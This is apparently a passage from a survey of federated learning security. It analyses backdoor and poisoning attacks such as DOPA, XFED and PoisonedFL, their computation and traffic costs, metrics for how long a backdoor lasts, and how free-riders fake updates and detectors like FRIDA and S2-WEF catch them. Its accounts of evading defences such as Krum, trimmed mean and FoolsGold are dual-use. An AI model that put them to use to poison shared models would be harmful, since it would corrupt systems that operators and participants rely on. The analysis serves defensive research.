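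Xie and colleagues also tested their attack against a defence that looks for clients whose updates keep the same signs over many rounds. They could evade it by flipping a small random portion of the signs each round, which weakened the attack only slightly.

### DOPA: one client and fifty rounds

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a backdoor attacker far fewer resources. The attacker controls one client out of 100, and the attack may last only 50 rounds. The server picks ten clients at random in each round, so the attacker's client takes part five times on average. The attacker does not scale its updates, and it does not know the defence or the other clients' data.

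DOPA focuses mainly on optimizing the trigger. The attacker makes several copies of the global model and trains each on a different part of its own data with a different learning rate, to imitate the variety among real clients. The attacker then adjusts the trigger until it works on all the copies, taking larger steps when similar changes would improve the trigger across the copies. A trigger that works on many versions of the model should keep working as updates from honest clients alter it.

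Qin and colleagues averaged the success rate over rounds 51 to 60, just after the attack window. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with moderately varied client data and one malicious client. A3FL is an earlier attack that also optimises its trigger. Neurotoxin confines its changes to parameters that honest clients rarely change in training.

| Aggregation rule | Neurotoxin | A3FL | DOPA |
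|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.76% | 99.20% | 100% |
| Norm clipping at 0.1 | 0.43% | 23.69% | 90.64% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.44% | 23.22% | 100% |
| FLTrust | 0.40% | 25.28% | 46.02% |
| Krum | 0.41% | 11.18% | 42.75% |

With much more varied client data, A3FL's success rate fell to 17.02% under FedAvg, while DOPA's stayed at 99.99%. Qin and colleagues then tracked DOPA's backdoor to round 2,000. Its success rate remained close to 100% throughout under several defences, and the attack stayed effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean. The 2025 attack in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* lasted more than 1,000 rounds after its malicious clients left, but those clients had been active for 400 rounds.

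Some of DOPA's success comes from the trigger alone, without poisoning. In some runs Krum rejected every update from the malicious client, and the trigger still worked 40% to 50% of the time. Qin and colleagues also tried a finished trigger on a model trained entirely by honest clients, and it succeeded on 50.38% of inputs. The 42.75% success rate under Krum is therefore not evidence that the attack changed the model. When the trigger works without poisoning, honest updates have no planted change to erase, which may also help explain why the effect lasts so long. The trigger's success without poisoning depended on the task. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of pictures with 200 classes, DOPA scored 77.98% under FedAvg and only 0.88% under Krum.

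Chance can also affect the result when an attacker has so few opportunities. A client with a one in ten chance of selection in each round will take part at most twice in about one of every nine 50-round windows. Qin and colleagues ran all their attacks with one fixed random seed, so their figures do not show how much the result depends on chance.

### Averages over the last tenth of training

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed replacing the success rate in the final round with two figures for the last 10% of rounds. Backdoor specificity accuracy (BSA) is the average attack success rate over those rounds, and backdoor specificity variance (BSV) describes how much the rate varies. If $W$ is the set of rounds in the last tenth and $|W|$ is their number, then

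$$\text{BSA} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W} \text{ASR}_t, \qquad \text{BSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W}\left(\text{ASR}_t - \text{BSA}\right)^2}$$

Despite its name, BSV is a standard deviation, so its unit is percentage points. The printed formula also has a small error, because with 100 rounds it adds up 11 values but divides by ten. The version above divides by the number of values it adds up.

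Chen and colleagues' reason for the change is that the backdoor task often conflicts with the main task, which makes the success rate swing from round to round. Take two invented attacks on a model trained for 100 rounds:

| Round | 91 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack S, success in % | 20 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 15 | 70 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 95 |
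| Attack T, success in % | 70 | 72 | 68 | 71 | 69 | 73 | 70 | 67 | 72 | 68 |

In the final round, S works on 95% of triggered inputs and T on 68%. But S has a BSA of only 40% and a BSV of 33.6 points, compared with 70% and 1.9 points for T. If the operator had released the model one round earlier, S would have worked on 5% of triggered inputs.

For untargeted attacks, the corresponding figures are byzantine degradation accuracy (BDA) and byzantine degradation variance (BDV). "Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for participants that may behave in any way. For each of the last rounds, the researcher subtracts the accuracy of the attacked model from that of a normally trained model in the same round. BDA is the average of these differences and BDV is their standard deviation. If the differences in three rounds are 10, 2 and 6 points, BDA is 6 points and BDV is about 3.3. The calculation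 needs a second training run without the attack, so an operator could not use these measures on a live system.

*Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) also reports the average of the last ten rounds alongside the final and best values, because those two values can hide large fluctuations. Results from different papers are hard to compare because the averaging periods differ. Dao and colleagues average over the last tenth of the attack, when the malicious clients are still active, while Chen and colleagues average over the last tenth of training. In a 2,000-round run like DOPA's, the last tenth of training would be rounds 1,801 to 2,000, long after the attacker had left. A strong but short-lived backdoor could therefore score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

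BSV and BDV also describe variation only within a single run. An attack could be steady within each run but succeed in some runs and fail in others, depending on how often the server happened to select the malicious client. Measuring this variation between runs requires repeating the experiment with different random seeds.

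## The cost of an attack in computation, communication and coordination

A malicious client has to do much of the same work as an honest client in a round. An attack's overhead is the work it adds to this, so measuring it starts with measuring the work of honest training.

### What honest training costs a small device

Memory is the hardest limit. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) points out that a device cannot take part if training needs more memory at its peak than the device has. Owners usually can't add memory to an IoT device, because the manufacturer builds the whole system into one chip. The server can wait for a slow device to finish, but waiting doesn't help a device that is short of memory.

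*EFFEKT* (2026) reports a test on real devices with two or four of 12 clients active. Power never exceeded 7 watts, and network use stayed within 5 megabytes per second. Power rose in proportion to the number of active clients, so the 7 watts is probably their combined total. The model's accuracy averaged 39.7% on the devices and 39.8% in simulation. Simulation can therefore predict accuracy well, but power has to be measured on the device.

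Suppose a phone draws 5 watts for 60 seconds of training, which uses 300 joules, or about 0.6% of a 15 watt-hour battery. An attack that doubled the training time would use 1.1%. The owner would hardly notice one such round, but 50 rounds in a day would use 28% of the battery for honest training and 56% for the attack. But phones normally train only while charging, so the extra energy would come from the charger and the owner wouldn't see the battery drain faster. On a battery-powered sensor that trained every hour, the extra drain would show.

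The choice of processor can affect energy use more than the amount of computation does. *FedX* (2025) compares training on the two processors of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for IoT products. The graphics processor (GPU) drew about as much power as the ordinary processor (CPU) but trained 3 to 31 times faster, so it used roughly 1/3 to 1/31 of the energy. An attack that doubled the computation on the GPU would still use less energy than honest training on the CPU.

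*RELIEF* (2026) describes a way to measure time, energy and communication that would also suit attacks. Two Jetson Orin boards, one rated at 60 watts and the other at 15, train in parallel, and the faster one waits for the slower. In every round, the researchers record each board's training time, communication time, waiting time, power, energy and upload size. They read the power ten times a second and add it up over the round to get the energy. Each configuration runs for 100 rounds with three random seeds. If one of two identical boards ran an attack and the other trained honestly, the difference between their measurements would be the extra time, energy and communication the attack used.

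### Why a slow attack can fail

Chen and colleagues describe rounds of fixed length, in which the server leaves out clients that take too long to train or upload. Extra computation delays the malicious update, so an attack can fail before the server applies any defence.

For example, in a round with a deadline of 120 seconds, an honest phone might need 10 seconds to download the model, 60 to train and 10 to upload its update.

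| Client | Computing during the round | Update arrives after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 seconds | 80 seconds | Accepted |
| Attack with changed labels | 60 seconds | 80 seconds | Accepted |
| Attack with doubled work | 120 seconds | 140 seconds | Dropped |
| Doubled work on a faster phone | 68 seconds | 88 seconds | Accepted |
| Doubled work, half of it done before the round | 60 seconds | 80 seconds | Accepted |

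If $D$ is the deadline, $T_c$ the time for both transfers and $T_h$ the honest training time, the client can do at most $m$ times the honest work, where

$$m \le \frac{D - T_c}{T_h} = \frac{120 - 20}{60} \approx 1.67$$

The limit is looser on a fast device, because the server must set a deadline that slower devices can meet. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which an iPhone 16 Pro ran an image model in 1.7 milliseconds and a Samsung Galaxy Tab S8 ran it in 3. The "faster phone" in the table has the same speed advantage, about 1.76 to one. The benchmark measured inference, so the ratio for training could differ.

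Preparing part of an attack before a round helps only if the attack doesn't need the newest global model. In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained triggers on a model close to convergence. Their CIFAR-10 model converged after about 200 rounds, but attacks started at round 100 already had a high success rate. A trigger prepared on a somewhat older model can therefore still work.

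If the deadline were 150 seconds, a device doing double the work for the attack would look to the server like an honest phone with a slow processor. The device's owner or a network monitor is more likely to notice the load. Hao and colleagues warn that the computation and communication required for long trigger training could raise suspicion.

In semi-asynchronous federated learning, the server keeps late updates. At regular intervals it combines whatever updates have arrived, usually giving less weight to those computed from an older global model. Suppose the server in the example combines updates every 60 seconds and makes each weight inversely proportional to the number of model versions that have passed. The honest update arrives after 80 seconds and enters the second new version with a weight of one half. The attack with doubled work arrives after 140 seconds and enters the third with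 a weight of one third, so it still counts but has a third less influence than the honest update.

*PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an untargeted attack on such a system and assumes that the attacker has enough computing power to prepare every malicious update in less time than the fastest honest client needs to train. In the experiments, an honest client makes one pass over its data. The attacker first trains a deliberately bad model, then adjusts a separate model for each malicious client for up to 15 rounds of optimisation. If each round is a pass over the client's data, the adjustment alone can take 15 times as much computation as an honest client's training. A phone could not do this in the time allowed, so the attacker would need a more powerful computer.

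Some of PoiSAFL's advantage over earlier attacks comes from the speed it assumes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, PoiSAFL lowered accuracy by 36.16 percentage points against a trimmed mean, while the best earlier attack lowered it by 11.79. Pang and colleagues attribute the earlier attacks' weak results partly to malicious clients that were too slow to take part in every round.

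### Attacks ranked by computation

| Computation compared with honest training | Examples | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Free-riding, MPAF, PoisonedFL | Simple arithmetic, without training |
| Equal | Changed labels | Ordinary training on altered data |
| Slightly more | Scaled updates, XFED | Ordinary training, then arithmetic on the result |
| About twice | FedThief | Trains two models |
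| More, by an unreported factor | DOPA, A3FL | Optimises a trigger, then trains on data that contain it |

Changing a label from 7 to 1 takes almost no time, and the client then trains on the same number of pictures as before. MPAF needs even less computation because the client skips training and only subtracts the current global model from a fixed bad one, then scales up the difference. PoisonedFL also skips training, and its results show that an attack can do severe damage with very little computation.

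Some untargeted attacks search for the largest change that a server would accept. Mouri and colleagues say that Min-Max, Min-Sum and an attack by Fang and colleagues typically do this by trial and error, for example by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers. Each trial requires comparing updates but not training a model, so the search takes less computation than trigger optimisation, although it needs information about other clients' updates.

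Optimising a trigger takes a lot of computation because every small adjustment requires running images through the model and working backwards to find which pixels to change. In Hao and colleagues' attack, malicious clients train one trigger for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, send the triggers to a coordinator that averages them, and repeat the exchange 40 times.

The paper counts computation in gradient steps, each of which processes one batch of examples. An honest client has 500 pictures in batches of 50 and makes five passes per round:

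$$5 \times \frac{500}{50} = 50 \text{ steps per round}$$

The server picks a tenth of the clients in each of 500 rounds, so an average client takes part 50 times and computes 2,500 steps in total. To train the triggers, a malicious client makes ten passes in each of the 40 exchanges. With the same batch size, that comes to

$$40 \times 10 \times \frac{500}{50} = 4{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

Preparing the triggers takes 1.6 times as many steps as an honest client's entire training. This comparison is rough because a trigger step doesn't compute changes to the model's parameters, so it takes somewhat less computation than a training step.

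Most of the attack's effect comes from this resource-intensive trigger training. The triggers succeeded on 88.83% of inputs on average when the malicious clients had also poisoned the model, and on 77.39% when no one had poisoned it. An attacker satisfied with the lower rate would not need to send any poisoned updates.

Hao and colleagues ran their experiments on an Nvidia 3090, a powerful desktop GPU. A complete run with 100 simulated clients took about ten hours. That time includes the honest clients' computation, so it doesn't measure the load on one malicious device.

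### How long DOPA takes

Qin and colleagues timed trigger optimisation for one round of DOPA, their attack with a single malicious client, and compared it with two earlier attacks.

| Dataset | DOPA | A3FL | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61 seconds | 179 seconds | 141 seconds |
| Tiny ImageNet | 153 seconds | 782 seconds | 420 seconds |

DOPA was 2.9 times as fast as A3FL on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 times as fast on Tiny ImageNet. Qin and colleagues attribute this to DOPA taking larger steps when its copies of the model agree, so that it needs fewer steps in total. DOPA was also the most successful of the three attacks against almost every defence in their CIFAR-10 tests, so the attacker did not have to give up effectiveness for speed in this comparison.

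The comparison with Neurotoxin is harder to interpret because Qin and colleagues do not describe Neurotoxin as optimising a trigger and do not explain which part of the attack took 141 seconds.

All these times come from one Nvidia 4070 Ti SUPER, a desktop GPU, not a phone or an IoT device. The paper also doesn't report how long honest training takes on the same card. The table therefore ranks the three attacks by speed but doesn't show whether DOPA's computational load is low for the kind of client it would run on.

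In the deadline example, an honest round takes 80 seconds, so another 61 seconds of optimisation would exceed the 120-second deadline even if the phone were as fast as the desktop card. On a device ten times slower than the card, the optimisation would take about ten minutes. The attacker would have to do it before the round or on another computer. Repeating the optimisation each of the five times the attacker's client was likely to take part would take about five minutes in total on the desktop card with DOPA and about 15 with A3FL.

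Small devices could also lack the memory to run DOPA, which works with three copies of the model by default. For ResNet-18, the image model in most of the experiments, the three copies' parameters occupy about 134 MB, and training needs further memory. Qin and colleagues found that the backdoor lasted longest with five copies when the server added noise as a defence, but five copies would occupy about 223 MB and require more computation at each optimisation step.

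### Traffic

A client normally sends one number for each model parameter. At the usual precision of four bytes per number, an update's size in bytes is four times the parameter count. The table gives update sizes for a small network that Mouri and colleagues used on MNIST and for three image models that Hao and colleagues tested.

| Model | Parameters | One update | Download and upload in one round |
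|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | 0.53 million | 2.1 MB | 4.3 MB |
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 million | 44.7 MB | 89.4 MB |
| ResNet-50 | 23.52 million | 94.1 MB | 188.2 MB |
| InceptionResNet-v2 | 54.32 million | 217.3 MB | 434.6 MB |

At 5 MB per second, the highest rate that *EFFEKT* recorded, a ResNet-18 update takes about nine seconds to send and an InceptionResNet-v2 update takes 43 seconds. Rounding each number to a single byte would cut the updates to a quarter of their size.

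A poisoned update contains the same number of values as an honest one, so sending it instead adds no traffic, whether the client changed its labels, scaled its update or spent an hour optimising a trigger.

Traffic grows when attackers share information. Suppose each malicious client sends its honest ResNet-18 update to a coordinator, which combines them and returns one malicious update for all to submit. Each client then transfers an extra 44.7 MB in each direction, which doubles its traffic to 179 MB per round. If 20 clients exchanged updates directly with one another, each would upload about 850 MB before sending anything to the server.

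Sharing updates also takes time. In the deadline example, an honest client finishes training 70 seconds into the round. Suppose the slowest malicious client finishes after 95 seconds and each transfer takes ten seconds. The coordinator has all the updates after 105 seconds, the clients receive the malicious update after 115 seconds, and the server receives it after 125 seconds. All the malicious clients miss the deadline because they waited for the slowest. Chen and colleagues consider attacks that wait for honest clients' updates impractical for the same reason.

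Sharing triggers can require much less communication. In the attack by Hao and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 trigger is the size of one picture, 32 by 32 pixels with three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Ten triggers take up 0.12 MB at four bytes per number. Exchanging them forty times in both directions takes just under 10 MB, less than a quarter of the size of one ResNet-18 update.

The saving depends on small images and few classes. For 224-by-224-pixel images and 100 classes, one set of triggers would take 60 MB, and 40 exchanges would move 4.8 GB per client, as much as 54 honest rounds with ResNet-18.

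### Attacking without coordination

Mouri and colleagues built XFED to show that malicious clients don't need to communicate with each other during training. They call an attack collusive if the clients share information while generating their updates. In their example, an attacker who needs 20% of a million clients must keep about 200,000 devices in contact. Phones join and leave unpredictably, firewalls may detect the messages, and the attack can fail if the coordinating server goes down.

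XFED's definition still allows the clients to start with the same program and aim, so the attacker coordinates them once in advance instead of in every round. Each client knows only its own data and training code, and the global models it has received.

The client first trains honestly, then pushes the result in the opposite direction. If the honest update is $\phi$, the malicious one is

$$\phi_m = \phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert}$$

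where $\lVert\phi\rVert$ is the update's length and $\mu$ is the distance by which the client moves it. With an honest update of length 1 and $\mu = 3$, the client sends an update of length 2 pointing the other way.

The distance must be large enough to do damage but small enough to pass as ordinary variation. Other attacks estimate this range by comparing several clients' updates. An XFED client instead estimates it from how much the global model changed in recent rounds, assuming that honest clients' models differ from one another by a similar amount. It uses medians, so a few unusual rounds have little influence on the estimate.

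Mouri and colleagues made 20% of the clients malicious and measured the loss of accuracy over the last tenth of training. The table shows the losses in percentage points for two settings. The first uses MNIST with 100 clients, all of which take part in every round. The second uses customer purchase records with 10,000 clients, of which 1% take part in each round. Min-Max requires the malicious clients to share their updates, and PoisonedFL uses fake clients.

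| Defence | XFED, MNIST | Min-Max, MNIST | PoisonedFL, MNIST | XFED, purchases | Min-Max, purchases | PoisonedFL, purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 44.7 | 41.9 | 43.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 14.0 | 61.0 | 44.2 | 62.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 4.7 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| Clipped clustering | 80.1 | 23.6 | 5.6 | 70.8 | 52.8 | 4.4 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | 6.9 | 72.8 | 55.1 | 4.6 |
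| FreqFed | 80.9 | 35.2 | 6.8 | 71.2 | 57.2 | 5.9 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 3.6 | 71.0 | 60.6 | 4.4 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The first eight rows are the defences that Mouri and colleagues say XFED bypasses, but the damage varies widely. Clipped clustering, SignGuard, FreqFed and FLAME all look for outliers or groups of unusual updates. XFED keeps its updates inside the normal range, and it ruined the model in both settings against these four. On MNIST, the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum limited the accuracy loss to between 12 and 15 points. An operator would probably notice a fall from about 95% to 80%, but the model would still be far better than guessing.

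XFED had no clear advantage over the other attacks where the defence was weak against all of them. On the purchase data, it did slightly worse than PoisonedFL under the trimmed mean and slightly worse than both other attacks under Multi-Krum. These results still support the main claim, because the XFED clients did about the same damage without exchanging messages.

FoolsGold should be the clearest test of independence, because it gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. Against FoolsGold, XFED did ten times as much damage as Min-Max on MNIST, but the two attacks did almost equal damage on the purchase data. Mouri and colleagues also found that FoolsGold's protection rose and fell as they increased the share of malicious clients, so they consider it unreliable.

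Only FLTrust consistently resisted the attack. It checks each update's direction, so a client that reverses its update stands out even if the update has an ordinary length. How well FLTrust works depends on the quality of the server's clean examples. In a test on the purchase data with 100 clients, XFED lowered accuracy by 8.83 points when 10% of those examples came from a single class. When 90% did, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.91% to 60.22%, and XFED lowered accuracy by 17.11 points.

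### What independence does not save

An XFED client has to store past changes to the global model. Mouri and colleagues recommend keeping the last eight, which would occupy 357 MB for ResNet-18, a considerable amount on a small device. The client must also read all eight to compute the medians. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* notes that moving data uses more energy than arithmetic, so the number of calculations would understate the energy required.

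The damage hardly varied as Mouri and colleagues lengthened the history from four changes to 36. Running time rose 9%, from 1,680 seconds with four changes to 1,833 seconds with 180. They do not report a run without the attack, so these times can't be compared with honest training. They host their code on Google Colab, a cloud computing service, and report no measurements on small devices.

The need for recent global models is a greater difficulty on phones. XFED assumes that the server sends every new model to all clients. In the system with 10,000 clients, each client has a 1% chance of being selected per round. A client that received the model only when selected would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting both models from two given consecutive rounds. Calculating eight consecutive changes requires nine consecutive models.

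Downloading every model would solve the problem but use far more data. The network for the purchase records has about 718,000 parameters, or 2.9 MB. Over 500 rounds, a client that downloaded every version would receive 1.4 GB, while one that downloaded only when selected would receive about 14 MB. Colluding clients could avoid the extra downloads by sharing the models they receive, but XFED does not allow this.

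Even when malicious clients don't need to coordinate, the attacker still needs many of them. On MNIST, XFED seriously damaged the model under five of the defences with only 5% of clients malicious, whereas earlier attacks needed 20% for a similar effect. In a system with a million clients, 5% is still 50,000 devices.

The argument against collusion is weaker in cross-silo projects. Mouri and colleagues consider colluding attacks unrealistic there because each client is an organisation with its own security and monitoring. Yet most of their experiments use cross-silo settings with 20% malicious clients, such as ten of 50. With XFED, those ten organisations' clients would not need to exchange messages, but the attacker would still have to control all ten.

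### Fake clients

An attacker can avoid using other people's devices by registering clients that exist only as software, as in MPAF and PoisonedFL. Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can run many such clients on emulators or virtual machines at relatively low cost. The clients need no training data, and one program can control them all.

Fake clients also keep the attacker from missing global models. In Xie and colleagues' set-up for PoisonedFL, the server would pick about 24 fake clients in each round, so the attacker would receive every new model and could use it for all the fake clients.

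Fake clients use the attacker's own computers and network connection instead of those of small devices. With ResNet-18, 24 fake clients would transfer a total of about 2.1 GB per round in downloads and uploads. The attacker could download less by reusing one copy of the model, but would still need to upload a separate update for each client.

Mouri and colleagues object that a server can verify its clients and detect the fake ones. This would hurt PoisonedFL more than XFED, whose clients are real participants. The objection is plausible, but their experiments don't include any verification, and in the comparison above they added the fake clients directly to the system. The results therefore don't show how many fake clients a real check would stop or how hard it would be for an attacker to pass one.

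## Updates sent without training, and how servers detect them

Free-riding goes furthest in reducing computation and energy use. In the earlier phone example, honest training took 60 seconds and used 300 joules per round. A free-rider needs only a few arithmetic operations per parameter, which a phone can do in about a second even for a model with millions of parameters. It still sends and receives as much data as an honest phone.

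Lin, Du and Liu (2019) gave two motives for the attack in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*. Some clients have no suitable data or don't want to use what they have, and others want to save computing power. The motive affects detection, because a client that has data can train whenever it expects a check.

### Ways to make up an update

| Update | How the client makes it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
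| Zero | Returns the global model unchanged | The server can see that nothing changed |
| Random weights | Draws each value at random from a chosen range | The range must match honest updates |
| Delta weights | Repeats the last change in the global model | Several free-riders would send identical updates |
| Delta weights with noise | Adds a small random number to each repeated value | The amount of noise must suit the model |

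Suppose four equally weighted clients take part and one is a free-rider. The parameter rose by 0.4 in the previous round. In this round, the honest clients send updates of +0.5, +0.3 and +0.1.

| Free-rider's update | Average of all four |
|---|---|
| None (client left out) | +0.300 |
| Zero | +0.225 |
| Random, here −0.2 | +0.175 |
| Repeated change, +0.4 | +0.325 |

The zero update shortens the step by a quarter, while the repeated change barely alters it. The repeated change does more harm when training changes direction. If the honest updates average −0.1 in the next round, the free-rider sends +0.325 and the parameter rises by 0.006 instead of falling by 0.1. In general, if free-riders hold a share $p$ of the weight and the honest updates average $h_t$, the global change is

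$$\Delta_t = (1-p)\,h_t + p\,\Delta_{t-1}$$

This is the formula for momentum, a common training technique that adds part of the previous step to the next one. It does little harm while the model keeps moving in the same direction, but it delays every change of direction.

### When training still converges

*Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2021) proves that free-riders who return the global model, with or without added noise, do not change where training ends up on average. Returning the model unchanged is a zero update, which shortens each step but doesn't move the point at which the honest updates cancel out. The result holds if at least one client is honest and FedAvg converges when all clients are honest.

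The proof also treats each parameter separately, assumes the randomness in training follows a normal distribution, and approximates each client's loss with a quadratic curve around its minimum. Real neural networks meet these conditions only roughly. The theorem does not cover repeated changes, and it describes long-run behavior, so it doesn't guarantee a good model by a given round.

We can estimate from the proof how much free-riders slow training. If honest clients train long enough in each round to reach their own best values, a deviation from the final model is multiplied each round by $p$, the free-riders' share of the weight. The deviation falls below a tenth of its original size in four rounds if free-riders hold half the weight, and in 22 rounds if they hold 90%.

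Noise leaves a lasting error. If one free-rider with share $p$ adds noise with standard deviation $\varphi$ in every round, the extra variance in the final parameter is, under the same condition,

$$\frac{p^2}{1-p^2}\,\varphi^2$$

The resulting standard deviation is 0.17$\varphi$ when the free-rider is one of six clients and 2.06$\varphi$ when it has 90% of the weight. A free-rider that wants a good model can avoid this error by reducing its noise to zero over time.

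In the experiments, five honest clients trained alongside 1, 5 or 45 free-riders. When the task was to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, final accuracy stayed within the range of 30 honest runs in all three cases, but with 45 free-riders the loss had not converged when training ended. Fraboni and colleagues explain that honest training reaches this accuracy early and then improves little, so slow convergence would have little effect on final accuracy in this task.

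### Why outlier tests miss a repeated change

In the example round, the server receives +0.5, +0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values removes +0.5 and +0.1, which are both honest updates, and keeps the fake one.

The same thing can happen with millions of parameters. The last global change is an average, which largely cancels out the differences between clients. It therefore tends to lie closer to the middle than an honest update does, and a test for distant updates is more likely to reject an honest client with unusual data than a client that repeats this change. A norm bound doesn't catch the repeated change either, because it isn't unusually long. ACE, the score-inflating attack, imitates the global change even more accurately.

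A free-rider that repeats an earlier change to the model can be detected if its update varies too little. When Lin and colleagues gave most clients pictures of only one digit, the values in the free-rider's update varied less than those in the honest updates. Adding noise can hide this difference.

Like XFED, the delta-weights attack depends on recent global models, in this case two. In one test, Lin and colleagues let clients join only some rounds, so a free-rider's two models were several rounds apart. The difference between them was too large, and the detectors caught all 20 free-riders among 100 clients. The attack therefore suits banks, which can join every round, better than phones, which usually join only some.

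### STD-DAGMM, the first detector

Lin and colleagues built their detector, STD-DAGMM, on an existing method for finding anomalies in high-dimensional data. A neural network compresses each update and then reconstructs it from the compressed version. The detector scores how unusual the combination of the compressed version, the reconstruction error and the standard deviation of the update's values is among all the clients.

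The standard deviation matters when the server applies only part of the average change in each round. If the server applies 30%, a free-rider that repeats the applied change sends an update less than a third as large as a typical honest one. The older method missed this free-rider early in training because small values are easy to reconstruct. STD-DAGMM gave it the highest score of 100 clients on MNIST, whether or not it added well-chosen noise. With 20 free-riders, no threshold completely separated them from the honest clients.

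The method requires nothing from honest clients, but it performed much worse in later tests. In *FRIDA*, Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) measured an F1 score of 0.29 for it when ten of 100 clients were free-riders who repeated the last change with noise. F1 combines the share of flagged clients that are free-riders with the share of free-riders that are flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1.

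### FRIDA and the traces of real data

FRIDA looks for signs that a client has trained, using existing techniques for extracting private information from updates. Two of its four tests use canaries, which are labelled examples (100 by default) that the server sends out in each round. Every client must train on them after training on its own data. One canary test checks whether the client's model has an unusual error on the canaries. The other checks whether the update is more similar to the changes the canaries would cause than to the changes that examples the client has not seen would cause.

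The remaining tests need no canaries. The server uses the last layer of the update to estimate how the client's data divide among the classes. The consistency test checks whether this estimate varies from round to round as much as an honest client's. The diversity test checks whether a blend of the global class mix and an even mix fits the estimate too closely.

Recasens and colleagues compared the tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients holding similar data. The free-riders repeated the last change with noise.

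| Test | F1, 10 free-riders | F1, 20 free-riders | F1, 40 free-riders | Server time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary similarity | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.97 s |
| Canary error | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 2.58 s |
| Class consistency | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.30 s |
| Class diversity | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.30 s |
| Length of the update | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.19 s |
| STD-DAGMM | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 16.62 s |

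Canary similarity remains effective as the number of free-riders grows because it evaluates each client separately. The other tests in the table compare clients with one another. Most flag any client whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average, so in almost every round they flag at least one client, even if all the clients are honest.

Honest clients have to do some extra training on the canaries. In the tests with eight clients, each client made one pass over 4,000 pictures and three passes over the 100 canaries, so the canaries added 7.5% to its work. A phone with only 100 examples of its own would do four times its normal work.

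The results were worse when clients held very different data. When one of eight clients was a free-rider using a more refined imitation of honest updates, canary similarity scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10, class diversity scored 0.66, and measuring the update's length alone scored 0.56. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, class diversity scored 1.00.

Honest clients can also add noise to their updates to protect their data, a technique called local differential privacy. Recasens and colleagues conclude that the class tests remain effective when clients do this. That holds for free-riders who return a noisy global model, against whom both tests scored at least 0.97. But against the repeated change, the consistency test scored about 0.6 and the diversity test between 0.16 and 0.39.

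FRIDA also reduces clients' privacy, because its class tests estimate the make-up of every client's data. For a hospital, that could be the share of patients with each diagnosis.

### Clients that stop training midway

A company may train honestly at first and stop when its budget or priorities change. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that this switch defeats WEF-defense, an earlier detector that adds up evidence over all rounds. Two honest rounds at the start were enough to hide many clients that later became free-riders.

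With Nakamura's method, S2-WEF, the server assesses clients anew each round. Every client reports a table of how often each parameter in the model's second-to-last layer changed by more than the average during local training. The server has all the past global models, so it can compute the table that a client would submit if it repeated the last change to the global model. It looks for clients whose tables resemble this one or differ from everyone else's. It excludes a suspicious group only if at least half its members exceed a threshold on one of these measures.

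The main tests used ten clients, one of which stopped training in the third round. The table gives F1 scores for the repeated change when clients held similar data. The Adult dataset contains census records.

| Dataset | STD-DAGMM | WEF-defense, each round judged alone | S2-WEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Adult | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

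S2-WEF scored at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings and 0.86 in the other. The settings covered five attacks, four datasets and both similar and dissimilar client data. STD-DAGMM may have done badly partly because Nakamura trained it on honest updates and then redistributed the data among the clients before the test.

False alarms are the main way detection harms honest clients. With no free-riders present, S2-WEF wrongly flagged 8.8% of clients per round on Adult and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, or about one in ten. Excluding their updates only reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.3% to 90.1%. But if the operator withheld payment for every flagged round, honest clients would lose almost a tenth of their income from the project.

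Clients must also examine the chosen layer after every training step and upload the table. The server compares every pair of clients, so ten clients require 45 comparisons and a thousand require 499,500. Nakamura therefore thinks the method may be impractical for large groups of phones.

The client supplies the table, so it could study the tables from its earlier honest rounds and forge similar ones. Nakamura suggests choosing the layer at random to make forgery harder, but leaves the problem for future work.

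### Reply times, trusted hardware and audits

A server that checks reply times could at most catch careless free-riders. In the earlier deadline example, an honest phone replied after 80 seconds, and a free-rider could reply after about 20. But the free-rider can wait another minute, which uses almost no energy. An honest client may also reply quickly because it has a fast processor or little data. Neither FRIDA nor S2-WEF uses reply time.

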